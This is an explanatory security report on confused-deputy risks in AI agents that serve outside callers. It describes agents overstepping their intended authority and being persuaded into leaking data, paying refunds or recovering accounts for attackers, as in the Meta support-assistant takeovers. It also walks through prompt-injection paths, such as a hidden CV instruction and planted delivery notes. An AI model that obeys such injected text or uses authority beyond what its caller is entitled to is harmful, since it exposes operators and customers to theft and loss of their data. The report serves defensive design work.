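# The Confused Deputy Problem in AI Agents That Serve Outside Callers

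## What a confused deputy is, and how an agent that serves outsiders becomes one

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority, meaning everything its permissions let it do, for someone who has no right to the result. The program holds permissions that the requester lacks, and it carries out the request with permissions its owner granted for another purpose. The name comes from a short 1988 article by Norm Hardy, a software architect, about a compiler that wiped out a company's billing records. Security engineers have since found the same fault in many other systems, including the web.

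The problem matters for AI agents because businesses now let them deal with outsiders. A supplier may run an agent that looks up orders and pays refunds, and the party writing to it may be a customer or a customer's purchasing agent, built by a different company. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, expect such interactions to become common as companies, customers and suppliers all deploy agents, some of which will deal with counterparties they have no information about. The supplier's agent works with the supplier's credentials, so an outsider who writes to it is in roughly the same position as the user of Hardy's compiler.

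### The compiler and the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that turns source code into something the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. A user running the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. This was safe at first because the compiler ran with the user's own permissions, so it could write the output only where that user could write.

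Tymshare's engineers later wanted statistics on which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler record them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. They built that file name into the compiler and gave the compiler an extra permission called the home files licence. This licence let a program write files in its home directory, which for the compiler was SYSX.

SYSX also held a file called BILL, which contained the company's billing information. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing, and the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the home files licence. The debugging output overwrote the billing records. Hardy does not say whether the user meant any harm, but the compiler would have overwritten the file either way.

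The fault is hard to locate. The code that wrote the debugging output put it in the file the user had named, as intended. Hardy says this code was correct when written and became wrong when the engineers added the licence, although nobody had changed the code itself. To see the danger in advance, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Even then, he adds, the right change is not obvious.

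### Why the repairs did not settle it

Hardy considers and rejects several ways for the compiler to check the file name before it writes. The compiler could refuse any file outside the user's directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the directory did not yet have that name when the programmer wrote the code, and some people had legitimate access to files there. It could refuse only BILL, but then someone would have to edit the compiler each time another sensitive file appeared in the directory. What mattered was whether this particular user had permission to write to the file, and none of these checks could determine that from the file name.

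Changing the operating system's general rules didn't work either. Each new clause that let programs open files in more cases created security holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke programs that had worked. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. The user gave it his own permissions by starting it, and Tymshare gave it more through the licence. Its programmers meant it to write statistics under the licence and debugging output under the user's permissions, but it could not specify which authority to use when it asked to open a file. The operating system granted the request if either authority allowed it.

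The engineers then added a system call (a request that a program makes to the operating system) that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could then open the debugging file under the user's authority alone, and an attempt to write to BILL would fail. This fixed the compiler's problem, but some applications soon needed more than two hats. Tymshare's system also had kinds of authority that had nothing to do with files. Hardy reports that nobody saw an obvious way to extend the call to those, and that the changes it required spread through the system. Moreover, the call protects nobody unless the programmer remembers to use it wherever the program acts for a user. Hardy's own remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, unforgeable references that both name a resource and permit its use.

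The compiler was vulnerable because it had ambient authority, which is authority that applies automatically whenever a program names a resource, whoever asked for the action. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that its user exercises without selecting it, and compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for a person if some rule allows that person through. The ordinary Unix command for opening a file works this way. The program supplies a file name but no credential, and the attempt succeeds or fails.

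Miller and colleagues retell the story in a simplified form, in which the compiler records the billing information itself and so has a proper reason to write to BILL. The accident still happens. The compiler can therefore go wrong by using a legitimate permission for the wrong purpose, which limits how much trimming permissions alone can help. They also caution that a program given separate keys can still be confused if it tries each key until one works, because it doesn't keep track of what each key is for.

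### From a compiler to an AI agent

In this report, an AI agent is a large language model with software that runs it in a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents by this loop, so a model that only answers a single prompt does not count as one.

The agent affects the outside world through tool calls. A developer gives the model a list of functions with descriptions. The model produces a structured request with a function name and arguments, and ordinary software executes it and returns the output. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, defines a tool call as any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or send something, including lookups. It cites a count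 of 177,436 agent tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a protocol for connecting models to tools. A growing share of those tools carry out actions.

The operator is the business that deploys the agent, writes its instructions and gives it credentials. A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a password, a secret key or a signed token. The agent often works through a service account, a credential that belongs to the agent or application and not to any one requester. The caller is the outside party that sends a request, whether a person or another company's agent. The called agent receives the request and acts on it with the operator's credentials.

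The service account plays the same role here as the home files licence. It covers every tool call the model makes, no matter whose message led to the call, so its authority is ambient. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, describes the agent as a deputy that uses privileges on behalf of the user. A small deviation in how the model follows its instructions can then cause a data leak or a transaction, while in a plain chatbot it would only produce wrong text. The formal definition in *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) fits both the compiler and the agent, since it requires only that the user lack a privilege, that the deputy have it, and that the user's request cause the deputy to exercise it.

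Unlike the compiler, a called agent usually has no second set of permissions to switch to. Tymshare's users lent the compiler their own permissions when they started it. An outside caller usually sends only a message, so unless the operator arranges something more, the agent has only the operator's permissions.

Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent approved for reading a calendar may later gain access to email, files or payments. It can then do more even though nobody has deployed new code, just as the debugging feature became dangerous without any change to its code.

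### An invented example: Harbor Parts and Alder Works

In this invented example, a supplier called Harbor Parts has 400 customers, including Alder Works, who have placed 12,000 orders in total. Harbor runs an order agent whose service account can read all 12,000 orders, read the stock table, and pay refunds of up to $5,000 each. The refund tool takes an order number, an amount and a destination bank account.

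Alder has 30 of those orders. When an Alder employee logs in to Harbor's web portal, ordinary software lets Alder read only its own orders and claim refunds of up to $500 on them, paid to the bank account on file. The order agent's account has access to 400 times as many orders as Alder may read, and its refund limit is ten times as high.

Alder now sends its own purchasing agent to deal with Harbor's agent, and the purchasing agent makes five requests.

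| Request from Alder's agent | Can Harbor's service account do it? | Could Alder do it in the portal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Give the status of one of Alder's own orders | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Give the price another customer paid | Yes | No, the order is not Alder's |
| 3. Refund $480 on Alder's own order, to a new bank account | Yes | No, refunds go to the account on file |
| 4. Refund $2,000 on Alder's own order | Yes | No, the limit is $500 |
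| 5. Say whether a part is in stock | Yes | No, customers cannot read the stock table |

If the only test is whether the service account has permission, all five requests go through, and Harbor's agent is a confused deputy. The database receives a valid credential from the agent, much as Tymshare's operating system found a valid licence.

Each wrong request has a different problem. Request 2 concerns somebody else's data. Request 4 concerns Alder's own order, and only the amount is over the limit. In request 3, the order is Alder's and the amount is within the limit, and the problem is in one other argument of the tool call. A rule such as "customers may use the refund tool" would allow requests 3 and 4 because, like Hardy's file-name checks, it doesn't test the fact that makes the request wrong.

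Request 5 has the opposite problem. Alder has no access to the stock table, but Harbor would want its agent to answer a yes-or-no question about a single part, and copying the portal's rules into the agent would block that. So neither column of the table gives Harbor the behaviour it wants.

### What changes when the deputy is a language model

Surapani and colleagues name three differences between Hardy's case and the agent's.

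The first is that the procedure that picks the action is probabilistic and depends on the prompt. Tymshare's compiler would have overwritten BILL every time someone gave it that name, and a patient reader of its code could have found out why. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the agent's choice as

aₜ ~ f(· | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

The action aₜ at step t is a random draw from the model f, given the user's prompt p, the record Trₜ₋₁ of earlier actions and their results, and the agent's stored memory Mₜ, which includes the operator's standing instructions. The same request can therefore lead to different actions on different days, and a small change in wording can change the result. A refusal in testing is evidence about how often the model refuses, but it doesn't establish that the model always will.

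The formula from which the model draws its action omits three items that Siu and colleagues include when they list everything that bears on whether an action is permissible: the current state of the outside systems the agent works on, the set of parties the system has authenticated, and a graph of which party may reach which resource. An operator can describe the permissions in the standing instructions, and the model will often act accordingly, but it weighs that description along with the rest of the text in its input.

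The second difference is that the chain of authority is longer in agent systems. Tymshare's case has a user, a compiler and an operating system. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five layers in an agent system: the human user, the operator, the main agent, any sub-agents it hands work to, and the tools and services at the end. Harbor's case adds another company on the caller's side. An Alder employee instructs Alder's agent, which writes to Harbor's agent, which calls Harbor's refund service. Each handover can drop a limit that the previous party had in mind. The refund service can identify Harbor's agent as the caller but may have no information about Alder.

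The third is that the harmful request may arrive as content. Hardy's user typed BILL in the compiler's field for a file name. An agent reads emails, documents and web pages, and any of these may contain text written to steer it. Text that causes a model reading it to follow the text's author in this way is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may treat that line as an instruction.

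Surapani and colleagues combine the three differences in one path, which they constructed as an illustration and do not present as a recorded incident:

1. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The agent opens a message that contains text from an outsider.
3. The text asks for something else, such as forwarding data or starting a payment.
4. The agent passes this on to a sub-agent that handles finance and fails to pass on the limit that the task was read-only.
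5. The finance tool receives a valid credential and makes the change.
6. The service at the end can verify who is calling, but it has no means of telling that a stranger's email prompted the call.

Every credential along this path is genuine, but step 4 drops the scope of the user's original permission, and no later step restores it.

Better models may reduce this problem without eliminating it. David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix because language models don't separate instructions from data. A database can, which is why careful programmers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. A language model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", unlike the classical kind, which engineers can repair. Xu and colleagues agree,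 but they cite his post for this view, so they don't provide independent support. Surapani and colleagues report that training models to rank instructions by source measurably lowers the rate at which they propose unauthorised actions. That reduction is useful, but an operator like Harbor still can't guarantee that the refund to the wrong account won't happen.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a confused deputy that attackers now reach through the content an agent was asked to read, but it traces the root cause to delegation that gives a subtask more authority than it needs, for longer than it should. Hardy's story supports this reading to some extent. Nobody at Tymshare mistook data for instructions, since the file name was only ever treated as a file name, but the billing records were still lost. Even a model with perfect resistance to injection could still be confused in this older way.

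### Two routes to misuse

There are, then, two routes by which an agent like Harbor's can end up misusing its authority, and they call for different checks.

On the direct route, the caller simply asks for something it isn't allowed to have, as in requests 2 and 4. This needs no trick or hidden text. The model understands the question correctly, the tool works, and Alder learns what a competitor paid. The caller might add text meant to override the operator's instructions, but a polite question may be enough if nothing in the system connects the caller to a list of what it is allowed to see.

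On the indirect route, the caller is honest, but text from a third party misdirects the agent handling the request. Suppose Alder's agent asks Harbor's agent for the status of Alder's own order (request 1), and the order record includes a delivery note written by an outside haulier. If the note contains an instruction and Harbor's agent follows it, the agent uses its authority on behalf of whoever wrote the note, and Alder may be the victim.

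The framework by Siu and colleagues shows why a single defence tends to miss one of the two. Under this framework, an action is secure only if the agent pursues an objective its user was entitled to set, the action serves that objective, the instructions came from an authenticated source, and information stays within permission boundaries. Indirect injection breaks the second and third conditions, because the action does not serve the task and the instruction came from an unauthorised source. If a user asks for another user's calendar without permission to see it, only the fourth condition is broken, because the request comes from an authenticated party and fetching the calendar is what that party wants. A filter for injected instructions will miss this request because it contains none.

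The graph also can't express every rule Harbor needs. A link between two parties is either present or absent, so it can express that Alder may reach its own orders, but not that refunds are limited to $500.

Identifying the caller helps a great deal on the direct route, because Harbor can check the request against what Alder is allowed to have, but it helps less on the indirect route. When a note in an order record hijacks request 1, Harbor has identified Alder correctly, but that offers no protection if the agent then acts on what the haulier wrote.

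Request 3, the $480 refund to a new bank account, has two possible explanations. An Alder employee may be trying to divert the money to himself, or someone may have sent Alder a forged email about a change of banks, and Alder's purchasing agent may have acted on it. In the second case, the injected text never reaches Harbor. Harbor's agent receives a request from the right customer, about the right order, for an amount within the limit, and Harbor cannot see what Alder's agent has read. Harbor doesn't need to, because the portal's rule that refunds go only to the account on file stops the payment in both cases, provided that something applies the rule to the agent's tool call.

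## Identifying the caller and assigning it a role

Harbor can check a request against Alder's permissions only if it knows that the request comes from Alder. A message that begins "this is Alder Works" doesn't establish that, because anyone can type it. So Harbor first has to work out who is calling and what evidence it has. It then has to decide how much weight the model should give the caller's instructions, which is a separate decision that can go wrong in different ways.

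### Three facts, and the difference between a claim and a proof

An operator needs to know which software is calling, which organisation runs it, and which person or account it acts for. When a customer logs in to a portal, the login establishes more or less all of this at once. With agents, the operator has to establish each fact separately. Many companies may rent the same agent product, so recognising the product doesn't identify the company. Even after identifying the company, the operator still doesn't know which employee gave the instruction, and that employee may have no authority at Alder to claim refunds.

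Harbor has proof of a fact when its own software has checked evidence that an impostor could not easily produce, usually a token (a signed or secret string). Everything else the caller writes about itself is a claim. Suppose Alder's agent presents a token that Harbor issued to Alder and writes that the purchasing manager has approved a refund. Harbor then has proof that the sender holds Alder's token, but the approval is only a claim. It may be reasonable for Harbor to accept that claim, since the two companies have a contract and Alder would bear the consequences of a false statement, but Harbor should know that it hasn't verified the approval.

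Ordinary software has to make this check before the model reads the message. A model can judge whether a message sounds like Alder, but an impostor can write one that does. The model also doesn't have the list of authenticated parties, as the formula of Siu and colleagues showed. If Harbor wants the model to know who is calling, its software must add the result to a part of the model's input that the caller cannot write to.

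The difficulty of identifying a caller depends on how the two companies are connected. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can issue all the credentials itself. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, which could cover how members prove who they are. Open environments have no central authority, and Reid and colleagues count agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that controls depend on. Harbor is fairly well placed because it already knows its 400 customers and can give each one a credential when it opens the account, which a business whose agent answers strangers cannot do.

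### The Instagram takeovers

In spring 2026 Meta's AI support assistant accepted the wrong evidence from thousands of callers. The callers were people, but an agent could have sent the same messages. Meta had introduced the assistant in December 2025 to help people who had lost access to their Facebook or Instagram accounts. On 1 June 2026, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported hackers' claims that they had used it to break into Instagram accounts. The claims coincided with takeovers of accounts belonging to the Obama White House, the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the senior enlisted leader of the US Space Force.

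The hackers asked the assistant to link a new email address to somebody else's account. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the assistant then sent a one-time code to the new address, and the code allowed a password reset. The code proved that the requester controlled the new mailbox, but it was no evidence that they owned the account. A code sent to the address already on file would have been evidence of ownership. Quartz (2026) pointed out that the attackers never needed access to that mailbox.

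The other evidence was weak too. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* reported that Meta appeared to judge ownership by location, which anyone can fake with a VPN, a service that makes internet traffic seem to come from elsewhere. In some cases the system also asked for a selfie, which attackers got past with AI.

Meta's explanation differs somewhat from the press accounts, in which the assistant attached a new email address to the user's account. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, the support tool "functioned as intended" and the bug lay in a separate code path. That code failed to check that the email address the requester gave matched the one on the account, so the system sent reset links to strangers' addresses that had no connection to it. In both versions, nothing compared the requester's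 address with the one on file.

If Meta is right, a more careful model would not have helped, because the comparison was never the model's job. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, came to a similar view from the published videos. They show misuse by the direct route, through a plain request with no trickery in its wording, and Willison (2026) doubted that the request even qualified as prompt injection. He objected to connecting a support bot to a system that let it skip the whole recovery process.

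The flaw stayed open for some time. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) record Meta's filing, which dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May and puts the number of people affected at 20,225. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites 404 Media's finding that Telegram users had discussed the weakness since March. The figure of 20,225 is probably a maximum, although The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* reports that hackers compromised "at least" that many accounts. In its Nebraska letter, Meta calls its state count of 37 an upper bound, because some of the people who reset their passwords may have been the real owners.

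### Did two-factor authentication stop the attackers?

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof at login, such as a code from the owner's phone, as well as a password. Reports differ on whether it protected Instagram users. Quartz reported that the flaw let attackers bypass it, and MacRumors said the flaw appeared to let them do so in some cases. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* relayed a claim by Jane Manchun Wong, an app researcher who once worked at Meta, that she lost a secondary account with two-factor authentication switched on, even after Meta had announced the problem was fixed.

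However, Krebs on Security reported that the hackers who released the method said it failed on every account with multi-factor login. They were advertising their exploit, so they had little reason to understate what it could do. Engadget corrected its story on 10 June to say that attackers had triggered password resets on protected accounts without compromising them. Meta likewise wrote in its letter that an attacker with a new password could log in only if the owner had not enabled multi-factor login.

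Part of the disagreement probably comes from confusing password resets with takeovers. An owner with two-factor authentication could find the password changed and the app logged out, which looks like a takeover even if nobody else got in. IBTimes UK's *The Chatbot Asked No Questions* (2026) reports that Wong had a changed password, repeated logouts and a string of reset attempts, though she also said that someone had seized the account.

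The flaw probably reached accounts protected by two-factor authentication, and the second factor generally kept the attackers out, though there may have been a few exceptions. TechRepublic's *Meta Instagram Recovery Flaw Exposed More Than 20,000 Accounts* (2026) noted on 9 June that Meta had not said publicly whether the flaw affected any protected accounts, and that several users had told BleepingComputer they lost protected accounts. Meta's figures can't settle this because the Nebraska count includes only users without two-factor authentication.

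Where the second factor worked, it did so because the owner had set it up earlier and the login system required it regardless of what happened in the chat. The requester could give the assistant a new email address but didn't have the owner's phone.

### ServiceNow: an email address as proof of identity

Unlike the Instagram flaw, which concerned human callers, a flaw in ServiceNow's software affected a channel built for other companies' agents. Many large companies use the software for IT support and other internal work. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security firm AppOmni, reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later. He describes it in AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*.

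ServiceNow had extended its chatbot interface so that outside bots and agents could talk to its AI agents. A caller on the new channels had to supply two things:

- **A secret string**, which was meant to authenticate the calling software. ServiceNow had shipped the same string to all its customers and never changed it, so anyone who learned it could use it on any customer's system where the channels were active.
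- **An email address**, which told the system whose account the caller was acting for. The system linked the caller to the account with that address and asked for no password or second factor.

The string therefore did not identify the caller, and the system accepted an unverified email address as proof of identity. An outsider who knew an administrator's email address could hold a conversation as that administrator, even if the company required a second factor at its own login page.

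Costello says that the impersonation alone carried little risk. The replies went to an address the attacker didn't control, so the worst he could do was send the support staff a misleading message. The AI agents made the impersonation serious because ServiceNow shipped every customer an example agent that could create records in any table. Costello's demonstration used it to create a new account with full administrator rights. ServiceNow later removed that agent.

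The system's dedicated agent-to-agent interface accepted only callers with an existing ServiceNow account, but the older chatbot interface gave access to the same agents without requiring one. Meta also traced its bug to a separate code path. An identity check protects an agent only if every route to the agent passes through it, and an operator who adds an agent to an existing system may not know all of them.

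Costello's attack was a demonstration, and no one is known to have used the flaw against a real company. The public record of the flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists no exploitation in its entry there, and The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence of any.

The ServiceNow agent acted with the permissions of the account to which the system had linked the caller, whereas the deputy in Hardy's case used an operator's broad permissions for a caller with narrow ones. A rule that an agent may do only what its caller may do would have allowed everything Costello did, since an administrator may create accounts. Any rule about what Alder may ask an agent to do likewise depends on the caller really being Alder.

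The two cases, with Harbor's situation added, show how narrow each piece of evidence is:

| Evidence | What it proves | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A name or email address in the message | Nothing | Everything |
| A secret that all customers share | The sender knows the secret | Which company and which person is calling |
| A familiar location | The traffic appears to come from there | Who sent it |
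| A code returned from an address the requester chose | The requester controls that mailbox | Whether the requester owns the account |
| A code returned from the address on file | The requester controls the owner's mailbox | Whether someone has broken into the mailbox |
| A token that Harbor issued to Alder alone | The sender holds Alder's token | Which employee gave the instruction, and what Alder's agent has read |

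### Operator, user or non-principal

Even after Harbor has properly identified the caller as Alder's agent, the model still needs a rule for how to treat the agent's messages. It receives Harbor's standing instructions and Alder's requests in one input, and sometimes they conflict.

Developers deal with this by training models to rank the parties. OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, centre on a "chain of command", which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, gives the order as OpenAI's platform rules, then the developer (the operator, in the terms used here), then the user, then guidelines, and says the model ignores untrusted data by default. Within a level, explicit instructions override implicit ones, and after that later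 instructions override earlier ones. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also commits the company, in its own consumer products such as ChatGPT, never to let customisation override a principle above the guideline level.

Anthropic has a comparable scheme for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude, and is also used in training. A principal is a party on whose behalf the model acts and whose instructions the model gives weight to. Anthropic names three principals for Claude, which are Anthropic, the operators who build on Anthropic's interface, and the end users.

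Another company's agent has no fixed place in either ranking. Harbor in effect chooses one when its software passes Alder's messages to the model as coming from an operator, a user, or a non-principal. A non-principal is a party whose messages the model weighs as information and need not obey.

To see what the choice changes, suppose Harbor's standing instructions consist of one sentence: "Answer customers' questions about orders and pay their refunds, up to $500." Suppose also that the model applies the roles perfectly. The five requests from Alder's agent would then go roughly like this:

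| Request | Caller as operator | Caller as user | Caller as non-principal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Status of Alder's own order | Done | Done | Done |
| 2. Price another customer paid | Done | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| 3. $480 refund to a new bank account | Done | Done | Done |
| 4. $2,000 refund on Alder's own order | Done, if the caller lifts the limit | Refused | Refused |
| 5. Whether a part is in stock | Done | Probably answered | Probably declined |

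Harbor's software can accidentally give an outsider the operator role if, for example, a careless template pastes the incoming message into the standing instructions. The message from Alder's agent then has the same authority as Harbor's own instructions. Under the rule that later instructions override earlier ones, a sentence from Alder setting a higher refund limit would replace Harbor's limit.

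The user role fixes this. Alder can ask for things but can't change Harbor's rules, so request 4 fails. As a non-principal, Alder's agent can't instruct the model at all, but the model still looks up Alder's order because Harbor has told it to answer questions about orders. Alder's message only supplies the order number.

Only request 4 depends on the caller's rank as it should, because no other request conflicts with a rule Harbor wrote down. Request 3 succeeds under every role because it is a refund of no more than $500, which Harbor asked the agent to pay, and Harbor's sentence doesn't mention bank accounts. Read literally, that sentence also covers request 2, which concerns an order, so the model has to infer that other customers' prices are confidential. It may well do so, though probably not every time.

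The result for request 5 does Harbor more harm than good because the strictest role blocks the harmless stock question, which Harbor wants its agent to answer, and still allows the refund to an unknown bank account.

Harbor could add to its instructions that refunds go only to the account on file, that customers may ask only about their own orders, and that the agent may say whether a part is in stock. A perfectly obedient model would then handle all five requests correctly whether Alder's agent is a user or a non-principal, so the improvement would come from the added rules. The model also needs information about which orders are Alder's, which can come only from Harbor's records and an identity check done outside the model.

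### Why a role cannot stand in for a permission

A role determines whose instructions take priority when two parties disagree. There are only a few roles, and all of Harbor's customers would normally have the same one. Alder and its closest competitor are both users, yet neither may see the other's prices. With 400 customers and 12,000 orders, there are 4.8 million customer-order pairs, and the order belongs to the customer in only 12,000 of them. Ranking operators, users and non-principals cannot identify those pairs, which requires a rule that determines permissions from the caller's identity, like the one the portal already applies.

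The Instagram case shows the same gap. Meta's support assistant was meant to help users recover accounts, and a person who writes to it about a lost account is a user. A check on whether the assistant was obeying the right party would therefore have passed. But the system had nothing connecting the user to the account they wanted to recover.

If Harbor treats Alder's agent as a user, the model may trust the agent's statements as it would trust a person describing their own wishes. But the agent is an intermediary passing on what someone else wants or what it read somewhere, and its report that a manager approved the refund is still only a claim. Treating the agent as a non-principal is safer in this respect because the model then takes the report as information, though it may still pay the refund if it finds that information convincing.

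Ranking helps most on the indirect route, as with the haulier's delivery note. OpenAI's ordering treats the note as untrusted data, so a model that follows the ordering ignores any instruction in it. The harm here comes from obeying the wrong party, the mistake roles exist to prevent. Requests 2 and 3 don't involve that mistake.

### How far roles lower misuse

All this assumes that the model keeps to its role, which models do only most of the time. The training that Surapani and colleagues describe lowers the rate of unauthorised proposals, but a caller who fails can try again with different wording, as many times as they choose. Reid and colleagues note that reliability, meaning consistent success over repeated trials, often matters more than the ability to succeed at all.

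Suppose a model wrongly obeys an outsider once in 1,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

which is about 63 percent after 1,000 attempts and 95 percent after 3,000. A purchasing agent could send that many messages in an afternoon unless Harbor limits its rate. Real attempts are not independent, and this probably favours the attacker, who can keep a wording that works and share it. The Instagram method spread in this way, with instructions circulating on Telegram. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that support bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as open to persuasion. A bot also answers far more callers than any one employee does.

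Training the model to respect roles makes failures rarer, but it doesn't limit the size of each one. If Harbor's model ignores its role once, the refund tool accepts any amount up to $5,000, because that is the service account's limit and the refund system doesn't enforce the $500 limit in the model's instructions. If the service would pay the maximum once on every order, the account could in principle send out $60 million. Harbor can lower these amounts only by changing what the service account is allowed to do.

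## Cutting down the authority the agent holds

Harbor can limit its losses most directly by applying least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions it needs for its work. The idea is old, and Surapani and colleagues don't claim it is new, but it is harder to apply to an agent than to a compiler. Kenneth Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, an article for the security training company SANS, points out that an agent's needs change with every task. It may need to read a database for one step and write to a different system for the next. An operator that can grant only fixed permissions ends up granting every permission that any task might need.

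### Taking the inventory

Before Harbor can trim anything, it needs a list of what the agent can reach. The procedure has four steps:

1. List every credential the agent holds, every connector (a ready-made link to another service, such as email), every data store, and every other agent it can send work to.
2. Next to each entry, write down which of the agent's skills needs it.
3. Remove the entries that no skill needs.
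4. Narrow the remaining entries, split them between separate agents or accounts, or limit how long they last.

Harbor should compile the list from the systems behind the agent, because the tool descriptions shown to the model can understate what it can reach. A tool called "get order status" may run on an account that can read every order. Hiding a tool from the model leaves the account's permissions in place, and the agent may find another way to use them. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) describes a case from Capsule Security, a start-up that sells protection for agents, in which a rule limited the files a coding agent could open, but the agent reached the same data by another path. Cutting the account's permissions would have closed both paths.

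Links to other agents need the same attention. If Harbor's agent can send tasks to a shipping agent that carries out whatever it receives, Harbor's agent in effect has the shipping agent's permissions. Hartman adds that permissions accumulate, so an agent may be able to do more than anyone intended for a single account even if each of its credentials is as narrow as it should be. Surapani and colleagues list limiting this kind of accumulation among the main unsolved problems in the field.

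Suppose Harbor's inventory turns up, besides the three permissions already described, a mailbox that the builder connected during testing and a link to a shipping agent that can change delivery addresses.

| What the agent can reach | Skill that needs it | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 12,000 orders | Order questions | Narrow to one customer's orders per session |
| The whole stock table | Stock questions | Narrow to a yes-or-no answer about one part |
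| Refunds up to $5,000, to any bank account | Refunds | Narrow to $500, to the account on file; move larger refunds to a separate internal account |
| The builder's mailbox | None | Remove |
| The shipping agent | Delivery dates | Narrow to date lookups |

ServiceNow's example agent, which Costello used to create an administrator account, would have belonged in such a table. It came with the product whether or not a customer had a use for it. The table goes out of date whenever somebody adds a connector, so Harbor has to redo it each time.

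### How much of Harbor's data is exposed

Harbor can put a number on the excess. The agent can read 12,000 orders and Alder is entitled to 30 of them, so the share that Alder could see only through misuse is

(12,000 − 30) / 12,000 = 99.75 percent

or 11,970 orders. Harbor's customers have 30 orders each on average, so the figure is about the same whoever calls.

Suppose Harbor replaces the agent with four regional ones, each covering 100 customers and 3,000 orders. The agent that deals with Alder can now read 2,970 more orders than it needs to serve Alder. A single failure can leak only a quarter as much as before, but the excess is still 99 percent of what the agent can read. For an agent that covers k average customers, the excess share is 1 − 1/k, which is one half even when k is 2. The number of exposed records is therefore a better guide to the possible damage than the percentage.

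The agent holds no excess authority when each session covers one customer. Ordinary software checks Alder's token, loads Alder's 30 orders, and gives the model a lookup tool that searches only those orders. If Alder's agent gets the model to look up a competitor's price (request 2), the tool returns nothing.

Harbor still has to serve 400 customers, so the loading software must now be able to read all 12,000 orders. The authority has moved from a model that any caller can try to persuade to a short program with one input, the customer number. This is an improvement, but the program is a deputy too. If it took the customer number from the model or from the caller's message, a caller could get another company's orders by naming that company, much as an email address was enough at ServiceNow. Anyone who steals the program's credential can still read all the orders.

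The separation also depends on nothing carrying over between sessions. If 50 average customers are connected at once and the agent keeps their records in one shared memory, it can reach 1,500 orders during Alder's session, 1,470 of which belong to other customers.

The same arithmetic works for refunds, again counting one maximum refund per order:

| Refund limit | Most the agent could pay out |
| --- | --- |
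| $5,000, on any order | $60 million |
| $500, on any order | $6 million |
| $500, on Alder's orders only | $15,000 |

The lower figures hold only if the refund system itself enforces the limits.

### One agent or several

Harbor could run separate agents for order questions and refunds. Text that hijacks the order agent, such as the haulier's delivery note, then can't use the refund credential, because the order agent doesn't have it. But splitting adds credentials to maintain and handovers between agents, where limits tend to get lost. If the order agent can forward any refund request to a refund agent that simply pays it, the split gives no protection. Splitting makes most sense where the agents have no link, or a link that carries only a few fixed kinds of request. Refunds are the obvious skill to separate because no other skill moves money.

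### Standing or task-length credentials

A standing credential works until somebody revokes it. Hartman proposes to replace such credentials with a broker, a service that issues a short-lived token for each task. His example is an agent that reads performance data from a cloud provider, queries a database, opens a support ticket and notifies the staff on call. With standing credentials, the agent always has access to all four services. Under Hartman's proposal, the broker gives it a read-only token for the performance data that expires after 60 seconds, and the agent requests another token before it queries the database. Hartman argues that an attacker who hijacks the agent while it holds the first token gets only that token and can't reach the other services.

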